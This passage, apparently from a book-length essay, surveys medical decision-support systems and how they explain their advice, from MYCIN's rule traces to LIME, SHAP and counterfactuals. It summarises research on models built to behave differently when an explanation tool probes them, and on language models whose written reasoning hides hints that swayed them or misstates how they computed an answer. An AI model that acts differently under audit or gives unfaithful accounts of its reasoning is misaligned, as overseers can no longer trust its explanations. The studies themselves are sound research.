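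Doctors also have little reason to spend five minutes on a question they believe they have answered. Hasman describes a study of a computer protocol for treating fractures, in which trainee doctors first said they were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. If such doctors consult a system only when they feel unsure, it will miss most of their mistakes.

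### MYCIN's blind test

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons from facts and rules supplied by human specialists. An early evaluation was hard to interpret because the judges disagreed about the best treatment and knew which advice came from the computer. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of the advice from the judges.

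A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put the ten prescriptions for each case into a standard format and shuffled them. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that a computer was involved, judged whether each prescription was acceptable.

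The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, so MYCIN performed at about the specialists' level. The study also covered only ten cases, and the judges often disagreed. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the judges preferred two drugs.

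More drugs are not always better, though. The doctors who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN chose drugs more selectively and still covered every treatable infection.

Despite this result, nobody used MYCIN routinely to treat patients. Its developers explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on another Stanford computer. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The specialists who maintained the program's medical knowledge were leaving Stanford, and the developers had become more interested in a new design. After work stopped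 in 1978, new antibiotics soon made its recommendations out of date.

The same team did get doctors to use a successor, ONCOCIN, which helped plan chemotherapy at Stanford's cancer clinic from 1981. It took five to seven minutes per patient, at least as long as the Leeds program. But using it replaced filling in a paper form by hand, and the computer printed the doctors' notes for them. Whether doctors use a system seems to depend on how much work it adds to their day rather than how long it takes.

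### The "Greek oracle"

Most of these programs covered one small area of medicine, but INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, covered nearly all non-surgical medicine. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, by Miller, Pople and Myers, describes a collaboration between Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a prominent physician who wanted to put some of his diagnostic expertise into a program.

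In 1982 Miller and his colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 published teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. It did about as well as the hospital's own doctors but worse than the experts who discussed the cases. It could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause and could not explain its conclusions. Its developers judged it too unreliable for clinical use, so doctors were right not to use it.

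*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) attributes the lack of widespread use partly to early developers' overambitious idea of what a diagnostic program should do. In the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor supplies the facts, waits and receives an answer. This wastes much of what she knows, because she has examined the patient and can often see at once that a suggestion is absurd.

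QMR (Quick Medical Reference) was a redesign of INTERNIST-1. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, it reflected its developers' belief in a more interactive approach under the user's control. For example, a doctor might ask which diseases could produce two findings together, rule out most of them, and look up a test for one that remained.

Someone did need to sift the programs' suggestions. Ten expert clinicians later wrote 105 difficult cases to test QMR and three similar programs. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, but on average only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses each program listed were relevant. A doctor who can discard the irrelevant ones may benefit from such a list, but one who already has a good idea of the answer may reasonably decide that it isn't worth reading.

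### What doctors said they wanted

MYCIN's developers had long believed that doctors would reject a program that could not explain itself. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 doctors about this, of whom 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and 61 were others connected with the university. The doctors rated possible requirements for a computer adviser on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

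| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **Explain its decisions to doctors** | 1.42 |
| **Be available at any time and place** | 1.14 |
| **Take little effort to learn or use** | 0.35 |
| **Never make an error in planning treatment** | −0.25 |
| **Never make an incorrect diagnosis** | −0.45 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 requirements, and freedom from error ranked near the bottom. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate the advice was. They recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that were "understandable and persuasive". Making explanations persuasive is risky, because they can persuade a doctor to accept bad advice as well as good.

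The survey measured opinions about systems that most of the doctors had never used. The researchers who ran it were already committed to explanation, and the doctors had ties to one university or an interest in computing. Most importantly, the ratings don't match what happened well. The doctors gave ease of use a low rating and thought such systems were unlikely to waste their time, but time and effort were among the main obstacles for both the Leeds program and MYCIN. MYCIN already had commands for explaining its reasoning, so explanation was not sufficient for acceptance, though it may be necessary. Teach and Shortliffe did allow for this in their first recommendation, which was to disturb doctors' existing routines as little as possible.

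### Drug alerts

Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that the common complaint about nobody using diagnostic systems had become misleading. No single program was widely used, but many simple systems and some complex ones were part of everyday medicine. Hasman thought support systems would spread only once they were built into the software that already stored patients' records.

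When a doctor enters a prescription, drug alert software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and conditions, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. MYCIN could also check whether a drug was unsuitable because of pregnancy or liver disease, but only if the doctor had started a consultation. An alert appears without extra typing, even when the doctor is mistakenly confident in the prescription.

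The disadvantage is that the alert also interrupts a doctor who is confident and right. She can usually dismiss it and prescribe the drug anyway (an "override"), so advice can reach her and still go unused.

Researchers often measure this with the override rate, the proportion of alerts that doctors dismiss. Like the acceptance rate, it does not show whether doctors dismissed the right alerts.

Suppose a system shows a doctor 100 alerts, of which only 10 concern a real danger to the patient. Dismissing them easily becomes a habit, and she may stop reading before she reaches one that matters. Designers can reduce the number of alerts by showing only the more serious ones. If they remove 60 of the harmless alerts but also lose 2 of the important ones, the doctor sees 38 alerts, of which 8, or 21%, are worth acting on. She then has more reason to read each one, but two dangerous prescriptions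 go through without any warning. Whether patients are safer depends on how many of the remaining eight important alerts she now notices.

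## How does a system generate reasons for its advice?

A doctor may want to know the reason for a drug alert before she dismisses it. The system needs two kinds of software to give her that reason. The back end works it out, for example by looking up which rule set off the alert. The front end presents it, perhaps as a sentence, as a chart or behind a button marked "more". The front end's design affects whether she notices a good reason, and a good design can also make a false one convincing.

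An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output. Suppose a program lowers a patient's dose because of her age but displays weak kidneys as the reason. The doctor finds this easy to believe, because weak kidneys are a common reason to lower a dose. When the patient's kidneys recover, the doctor expects the recommended dose to go up, but it stays the same.

### From a click to an explanation

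*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general plan for building software that explains machine-learning models. It distinguishes the explanation interface, which people see and use, from the whole explanation system, which it divides into five components.

Suppose a doctor clicks to ask why a program puts her patient's risk of a heart attack at 40%. The interface component turns the click into a request. The orchestration and governance component checks that she is allowed to see the answer, then passes the request to the explanation component. That component works out the reasons, and may do so by running the risk model hundreds of times on altered copies of the patient's record. It gets those predictions from the model component and any comparison records from the data component, which can also store the finished explanation.

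Storing explanations saves time, which matters because some methods need far more computing than others. Labarta and colleagues cite research showing that a computer has to respond within about a second to avoid interrupting a user's train of thought. But a stored explanation can go out of date. If a hospital installs a new risk model on Monday and the screen shows an explanation saved on Friday, the explanation describes a model that no longer gives the advice. Labarta and colleagues therefore want the system to record which model, data and settings produced each explanation. They have built one system on this plan, for searching and adjusting the internal components of models that handle images and text. That is some evidence that programmers can follow the plan, but little evidence that the explanations are right, which depends on the method used to generate them.

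### MYCIN's rule traces

The oldest of these methods is to show the user the rules that the program applied. MYCIN, the Stanford antibiotics program, had several hundred rules of the form "if these conditions are true, draw this conclusion". According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN mostly chained these rules backward from a goal, rather than forward from the known facts. It looked for rules that could settle the goal and treated each unknown condition in those rules as a new goal. It prompted the doctor for any fact it needed that only she could supply.

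Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example that runs through two rules:

1. The goal is to identify a bacterium. Rule 003 can do this if MYCIN knows the bacterium's category.
2. Rule 037 can settle the category. Three of its conditions concern the bacterium's appearance and its need for oxygen, and MYCIN has already established those. The fourth is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.
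3. No rule settles the fourth condition, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

Instead of answering MYCIN's question, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037 in English, listing the conditions it had already established separately from the one it was asking about. If she typed WHY again, it went up a level and displayed Rule 003. HOW traced the reasoning in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its source. If she asked how MYCIN knew about the bacterium's need for oxygen, it named the rule that had led to this conclusion. If she asked about the result of a laboratory stain, it replied that she had supplied it herself in question 11.

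To explain its advice, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals during each consultation and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. The program moved up the tree to answer a WHY question and down it to answer HOW. It could also use the records of failed rules to explain why it had not reached some other conclusion. It produced the English text from templates, one for each of the only 60 basic functions used in the rules, so a new rule built from those functions needed no new text.

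The alternative to a rule trace was to write every explanation in advance. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, calls this canned text and points out that a programmer can change the code without changing the explanation. For example, a program might refuse patients under 16 and display a message saying so. If someone lowers the limit in the code to 12 but forgets to update the message, the explanation is false, and users can't tell from the screen. A rule trace avoids this problem because the program builds the explanation from the same rule it applies.

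Traces are therefore faithful, but they are hard to read. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, notes that MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid, and that programmers add rules for bookkeeping and efficiency, which then appear in explanations as if they were medical reasoning. Nunes and Jannach (2020), whose *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* covers 217 studies, add that non-experts often found such rule chains hard to understand, so in many cases only the developers used them.

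### What did MYCIN's numbers mean?

Most of MYCIN's rules gave evidence for a conclusion without proving it, so each came with a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them like this:

combined factor = X + Y × (1 − X)

If one rule gives a conclusion a certainty of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

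Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes a case in which eight or nine rules support a conclusion with a combined factor of 0.999, while a single rule counts against it with a factor of 0.8. MYCIN originally subtracted the second number from the first, leaving 0.199. Because the program ignored anything at or below 0.2, one opposing rule cancelled all the others. From about 1977, the developers divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers (ignoring signs), which in this case gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99.

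The specialists who chose MYCIN's factors usually combined how likely something was with how much it would matter, so a factor of 0.8 does not mean an 80% probability. MYCIN's explanations could mislead mainly because it is easy to read the factors as probabilities. For example, one rule suggests treating burned patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns. The specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. That is a sensible reason to treat it, but a doctor who sees the number cannot tell how much of it reflects probability and how much reflects caution.

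The combined factor also rises quickly as rules accumulate. Five rules with a factor of 0.3 each combine to give 0.83, and ten give 0.97. If all ten depend on much the same symptom, the program is counting that symptom ten times. The Leeds program for abdominal pain similarly counted overlapping findings more than once.

The developers knew about many of these weaknesses by January 1976, when one of them, Edward Shortliffe, wrote a memo proposing alternatives. They kept the original scheme, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN's recommendations were so good. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors contradicted the formulas for combining them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend belief networks instead, which represent the links between facts as probabilities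 and so follow the rules of probability theory.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood every word of the rule but didn't know why it was correct.

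The program did not contain the reason for the tetracycline rule. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sets out the missing steps. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth, this permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so its specialists had never written it down. Wallis and Shortliffe mention another rule, for giving two antibiotics together, that does not explain that they work better in combination.

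The reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases. If only tetracycline will cure a child's life-threatening infection, a doctor who knows that the drug's risk is stained teeth will probably give it, but one who knows only the rule against giving it to children might think it is poisonous to them.

Clancey discovered how limited MYCIN's explanations were when he tried to teach medical students with its rules. When a user typed WHY in response to a question, the program reported only which rule needed the answer and what that rule would conclude. It could not explain, for example, why it asked about alcoholism before steroids. It did so because it tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers followed the order in which people had typed the rules in.

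Some conditions also looked like medical evidence when they weren't. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking about children's drinking. Although the trace accurately reflected the program, a student who read it could easily conclude, wrongly, that being an adult was itself a sign of the infection.

Southwick uses a car that has broken down to illustrate three kinds of explanation that follow from Clancey's analysis.

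| Kind of explanation | What it gives the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace** | The rule that the program used | The engine spluttered, which can mean a faulty fuel filter |
| **Strategic** | The program's reason for looking there | The symptoms pointed to the fuel system, so the program checked it first |
| **Deep** | The cause behind the rule | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor |

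A program can produce the second and third kinds of reason only if someone has written down the extra knowledge. Clancey's redesign, NEOMYCIN, stored its strategy separately from its medical facts. If a doctor asked why it mattered whether a patient had been in hospital recently, the program could reply that it was asking about the patient's medical history to fill in missing information.

Deep explanations have no natural stopping point. They could go on from stained teeth to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey suggests stopping at something the reader already understands, and most people are satisfied with stained teeth. But a satisfying explanation can still be wrong. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited that explanation, although the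 sign is still useful.

By 1993, Clancey preferred to treat such justifications as a record of why people had designed a rule as they did, which later users could question and revise. He no longer thought of them as objective proof that the rule was correct.

### XPLAIN kept the reasons

Swartout had a similar problem with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous if the dose is even slightly too high. The program reduced the dose for patients who were likely to be sensitive to the drug, such as those with high blood calcium.

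The original program could describe its own code in English. For a patient with high calcium, it reported that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for reducing the dose. In 1979, Swartout had medical students and doctors try the program and found that they also wanted justifications. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He compares the program to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

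His solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisory program and recorded how it did so. It worked from two collections of knowledge. The domain model contained facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis each make parts of the heart more likely to start setting their own rhythm. The domain principles were general methods, such as checking whether a patient is unusually sensitive to a drug and adjusting the dose if so.

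To write the part of the program that handles calcium, XPLAIN would start with the goal of giving digitalis safely, find the principle about sensitive patients, and search the domain model for anything that adds to the drug's dangerous effects. High calcium does, so XPLAIN would write an instruction to test for it and reduce the dose if it was present, and record the principle and facts behind the instruction. When a doctor later asked why the dose was lower, the system could use this record to answer that high calcium and digitalis both disturb the heart's rhythm.

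Because the instruction and its justification come from the same facts, nobody can change one and forget the other, but a mistake in those facts affects both. If the domain model wrongly listed a harmless condition as a danger, XPLAIN would reduce the dose for it and give a well-constructed medical reason. Someone also has to write the domain model, and Swartout's demonstration covered only the major parts of one program for one drug.

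A successor project applied the idea to advice on computer programming. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes a system that recommended replacing one command with another and could explain that the new command was more general, which would make the program easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree with that recommendation and argues that this makes the reason more important. A programmer who knows the reason can decide that it doesn't apply to her, rather than just obeying or ignoring the recommendation.

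### Simple copies of complicated models

All of these methods start with knowledge that a person wrote down. A machine-learning model has only its weights, and a large model may have billions of them. A complete trace of its calculation would be faithful, but no doctor could use such a long list of multiplications. Most explanation methods for these models therefore ignore the model's internals and study how its output changes with its input.

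One approach is to build a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to the patient's. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the best-known version, LIME, in 2016. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies most like the real patient more heavily, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

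The explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the patient. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% to anyone with a blood pressure below 160 and 30% to everyone else, and the patient's blood pressure is 150. If the copies range from 145 to 155, the risk never changes, and the explanation is that blood pressure makes no difference. If they range from 130 to 170 and are weighted equally, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.56 percentage points per unit, and the explanation is that blood pressure has a large, steady effect. Neither explanation shows that blood pressure affects the model's output only through a jump at 160.

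### Dividing the risk between features

A Shapley attribution divides a prediction among the features that went into it. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to share out the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it into SHAP, a popular tool for explaining models.

A model with two features, A and B, might give a risk of 10% with neither feature, 20% with A alone, 15% with B alone and 40% with both. For a patient with both, the method divides the 30-point increase between A and B. It adds the features in every possible order, records how much each one raises the risk when added, and averages each feature's increases across the orders.

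| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| **A first, then B** | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 20 (from 20% to 40%) |
| **B first, then A** | 25 (from 15% to 40%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
| **Average** | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The two averages must add up to 30. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, so software often estimates the averages from a sample.

Without A, the predicted risk would fall by 25 points, from 40% to 15%, but a doctor who sees "A: 17.5 points" may think it would fall by only 17.5. On their own, A adds 10 points and B adds 5, and having both adds another 15. The method gives half of those 15 points to each feature, and the final numbers don't show that the two interact.

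The numbers also show only how each input changes the model's prediction, which can differ from its effect on the patient. If A is a drug that doctors mostly prescribe to very ill people, the model may learn that patients who take it tend to die. A then gets 17.5 points of risk, although the drug may be keeping the patient alive. In that case, stopping the drug could kill her even though her predicted risk would fall.

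A feature's measured contribution also depends on what the software compares it with. The software can change "takes this drug" to "does not take this drug", but it cannot remove a patient's age, so it has to substitute another one. The contribution of being 70 is different when the comparison is with 40 instead of 65. Mixing real and substituted values can also create impossible patients. MYCIN had a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, but a program that swaps features one at a time may well give a model the data of a pregnant man and include the result in its average.

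Someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit these artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that used race to make predictions about real people but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked like one of the explanation software's altered copies. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless feature. Because these models were built to deceive, the experiment doesn't show how often explanations of ordinary models are this misleading, but it does show that an auditor should not rely on this kind of explanation alone.

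### What would have changed the advice?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have led to different advice. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without explaining the model's internal workings. The software searches for the smallest change that would alter the recommendation.

Suppose a hospital recommends treatment when the risk in the two-feature example is above 30%. The patient's risk is 40%. It would be 15% without A and 20% without B, so removing either would have changed the advice. The explanation "You would not need treatment if you did not have B" is true, but she couldn't tell from it that A matters more. A designer has to choose which counterfactual to show, and a lender or an insurer might prefer the one that attracts the fewest complaints.

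A counterfactual can also be true of the model but useless as advice. Telling a patient that she would be at low risk if she were ten years younger does not help her. If a model uses gym membership as a sign of good health, buying a membership may lower her risk score, but it will do little for her heart if she never goes.

### Models that people can read

Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation, such as a short list of rules, a points score or a small formula like the one for washing machines selling out. The explanation is then exact, not an approximation of the model. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her argument is strongest when a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, which somebody has to test for each problem.

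A readable model can still be misleading. Rich Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues describe an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers had trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and one model learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed care.

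The rule accurately described what the model did, but it was badly wrong as medical guidance. Doctors could see the rule and knew enough to object to it. An opaque model trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

### Reasons written by language models

A reason that a language model writes after its answer cannot have helped produce that answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and this text can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Even so, the written reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer.

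In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning would have led a reader to think the model had reached its answer without the hint.

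In medicine, for example, a system might read a referral letter containing "probably appendicitis" and give the same diagnosis, citing the location of the pain and the patient's temperature. The surgeon takes this as a second opinion, though it may largely repeat the first.

Another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no planted hints. Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model consistently answered yes to both and wrote a reasonable-sounding argument each time. At least one of those arguments must have justified an answer the model was already inclined to give. The researchers found this pattern in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet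 when it reasoned before answering.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly in one study and almost perfectly in the other. The river questions reveal a problem only when a model contradicts itself. A hint can push a model towards one answer without causing a contradiction, so a model can pass the river test even if its explanation omits what influenced its answer. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and later models may behave differently.

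In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. The researchers traced these steps through a surrogate, a simplified replacement for the network, so their account is an approximation.

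Designers can regain some of MYCIN's advantages by recording what happens outside the language model. If the adviser that recommended 4,000 extra washing machines ran a forecasting program, the software can log the program's input and output. The marketing manager can then check where the 4,000 came from without relying on the adviser's account. The log will not show whether the recommendation also depended on the rumour about a competitor that she had typed in earlier. To find out, she can delete the rumour and ask again, preferably several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

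## What should users be shown, and when?

Suppose a hospital's prescribing software correctly determines that a patient needs a lower dose because of weak kidneys. Its designers still have to decide how to tell the doctor. They choose the content (the laboratory result, or a sentence about how the kidneys clear the drug), the form (text, a chart or a coloured bar) and the timing (while she is choosing the dose, or after she has signed the prescription). They also decide whether the reason appears automatically or only when she clicks.

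### Before the advice or after it

Explanations usually arrive after the advice and justify it. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, call these feedback explanations and contrast them with feedforward explanations, which users receive before the recommendation, while they are still entering information. Both terms come from research on learning, which Dhaliwal and Benbasat turned to because designers since MYCIN had assumed that knowledge-based systems need explanations, without a theory of why anyone would use those explanations.

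For example, an accountant might use a system to judge whether a failing company can be rescued. As she enters the company's current ratio, a note beside the box explains that this is short-term assets divided by short-term debts, and that a company with a ratio below 1 may have trouble paying its bills. This note is a feedforward explanation and is the same for every company. The system then recommends closing the company and explains that its ratio has fallen from 1.1 to 0.7 in a year. This second explanation is a feedback explanation, which is specific to the company being assessed.

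The note cannot persuade the accountant to accept a recommendation she hasn't seen, but it can still influence her judgment. Supermarkets often have ratios below 1, because customers pay at the till weeks before the shop pays its suppliers. If the note leaves this out, she may mistake a healthy supermarket for a failing one.

### Who reads explanations?

In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed earlier experiments, mainly with expert systems and similar programs. They concluded that explanations matter to people when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular fact to carry on. People don't bother with explanations that take too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend writing explanations about the case at hand, and either showing them automatically where they won't get in the way or putting them behind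 a link.

Users who open explanations only when the advice looks wrong won't open them when incorrect advice seems plausible, which is when they most need them. Showing explanations automatically avoids this problem, but users may learn to skip them, as doctors do with drug alerts.

Gregor and Benbasat also expected people to accept an explanation more readily if it followed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs both evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. MYCIN's tetracycline rule lacked that reason. Supplying a reason gives a doctor something to check, but it could also make a mistaken rule more convincing.

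A 2006 experiment examined how the use of explanations varies with experience. Its participants were 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 more junior. They made a complex judgement using a fully working system that offered feedback explanations, feedforward explanations and definitions. Earlier experiments had used mock-ups that generally offered only feedback explanations.

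The juniors used feedforward explanations more than the partners and managers did, and feedback explanations less. They also looked up more definitions, while the partners and managers preferred explanations of procedure. This fits Gregor and Benbasat's account if the juniors were mostly trying to learn and the partners and managers were mostly checking the system's answer against their own.

Participants were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Senior professionals who used feedback explanations also followed it more, and their adherence rose with the number they used. Experience evidently did not prevent explanations from persuading them. But adherence, like the acceptance rate, does not show whether people were right to follow the advice. The link between reading explanations and following the recommendation is also hard to interpret, because participants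 chose which explanations to open. A partner may have changed their mind after reading an explanation, or may have already agreed and opened it to find support.

### One skin lesion, four displays

A system can support a decision without recommending anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) uses the example of a doctor identifying a lesion on a patient's back. Its location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding suggest basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis. The table compares four ways to present such a case, using invented wording and percentages.

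| Format | The doctor's first step | What she then sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation with reasons** | Enters the findings | "Basal cell carcinoma, because of the location, colour, scarring and bleeding" |
| **Critique of her plan** | Enters the findings and her plan to treat a basal cell carcinoma | "The asymmetry and recent colour change do not fit. Rule out melanoma before treating" |
| **Probabilities** | Enters the findings | Basal cell carcinoma 48%, melanoma 40%, actinic keratosis 8%, others 4% |
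| **Evidence without a recommendation** | Enters the findings, then picks a diagnosis to examine | The findings for and against that diagnosis |

The recommendation is the quickest display to read. If the doctor had the same diagnosis in mind, she can check whether she had it for the same reasons. But this display leaves out the findings that don't fit the diagnosis. Some systems would let her ask why the answer is not melanoma, but Tim Miller points out that the reply defends the original answer without setting out the case for melanoma.

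The percentages show a near tie, which the recommendation alone does not. Melanoma is much more likely to spread, so a doctor who sees 40% may well test for it first, even though it is not the most likely diagnosis. She can rely on the figure only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 40 of every 100 lesions given a 40% chance of melanoma turn out to be melanoma. The Leeds program for abdominal pain could be poorly calibrated because of its double counting. Percentages alone also give the doctor no reasoning to check.

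Tim Miller worries that people will fixate on the highest percentage just as they fixate on a recommendation. One of his suggestions is to highlight the few most likely diagnoses, perhaps without their probabilities. Leaving them out keeps doctors from fixating on the highest number, but a doctor looking at three highlighted diagnoses can't tell which has a 40% chance and which has 8%.

### Comments on the doctor's own plan

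Researchers were already building critiquing systems in the early 1980s. Perry Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, describes ATTENDING, a program that criticised a doctor's anaesthetic plan and discussed the risks of different choices. Trainee anaesthetists were using it experimentally at the time. Miller, who worked at Yale, did not want to build a system that told doctors how to practise medicine. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, treat critiquing as a form of explanation that follows the doctor's thinking, whereas MYCIN's explanations followed the program's rules. A spell-checker works similarly, leaving most of the text alone and marking what looks wrong.

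In *Critiquing*, Gertner (1994) gives the example of an inexperienced surgeon treating a patient with a gunshot wound in the abdomen. The patient is losing blood rapidly, and the surgeon plans a CT scan followed by an operation. A senior colleague interrupts to explain that an abdominal X-ray would provide the same information faster, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upwards.

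Gertner designed a program, TraumaTIQ, to make comments of this kind. It inferred the surgeon's goals from his orders, evaluated his plan, and picked out the errors likely to matter. It then described these in a short text, leaving out anything a surgeon would already know. Staff need time to prepare a scan, so a comment can arrive after the surgeon orders the scan but before anyone performs it.

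Experts who judged the actual care of 97 trauma patients found it unacceptable in 14 cases, compared with 4 for the plans of TraumAID, the larger system to which TraumaTIQ belonged. A later report with the same title, *Critiquing*, compares TraumaTIQ's comments on 97 real plans with those of three trauma experts. The program made 70% of the comments that at least two experts had made, but only 48% of those that a single expert had made. These percentages don't measure how many unnecessary comments the program made, which would matter a great deal to a surgeon in a hurry.

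When a critiquing system displays nothing, the user can't tell from that alone whether it found no fault with the plan, misinterpreted the plan, or lacked the relevant knowledge. A system that compares each plan with its own preferred one may also criticize a good alternative.

Some later systems use published guidelines as their standard, so a doctor who disagrees can at least look up the guideline. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes ASTI 3, which compares prescriptions with five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and generates text explaining why a doctor should not prescribe a particular treatment.

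### Evidence without a recommendation

The last row of the table is Tim Miller's proposal, evaluative AI. He compares the usual design to a friend called Bluster, who always announces an answer and then defends it. Evaluative AI is like another friend, Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and tells you what counts for and against that idea and any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. At one talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But they were choosing between descriptions, and might choose differently after using both kinds of system when busy.

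The software needs a way to decide which side a finding belongs on. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. In its basic form, this is:

weight = log (chance of the finding with the diagnosis ÷ chance of the finding without it)

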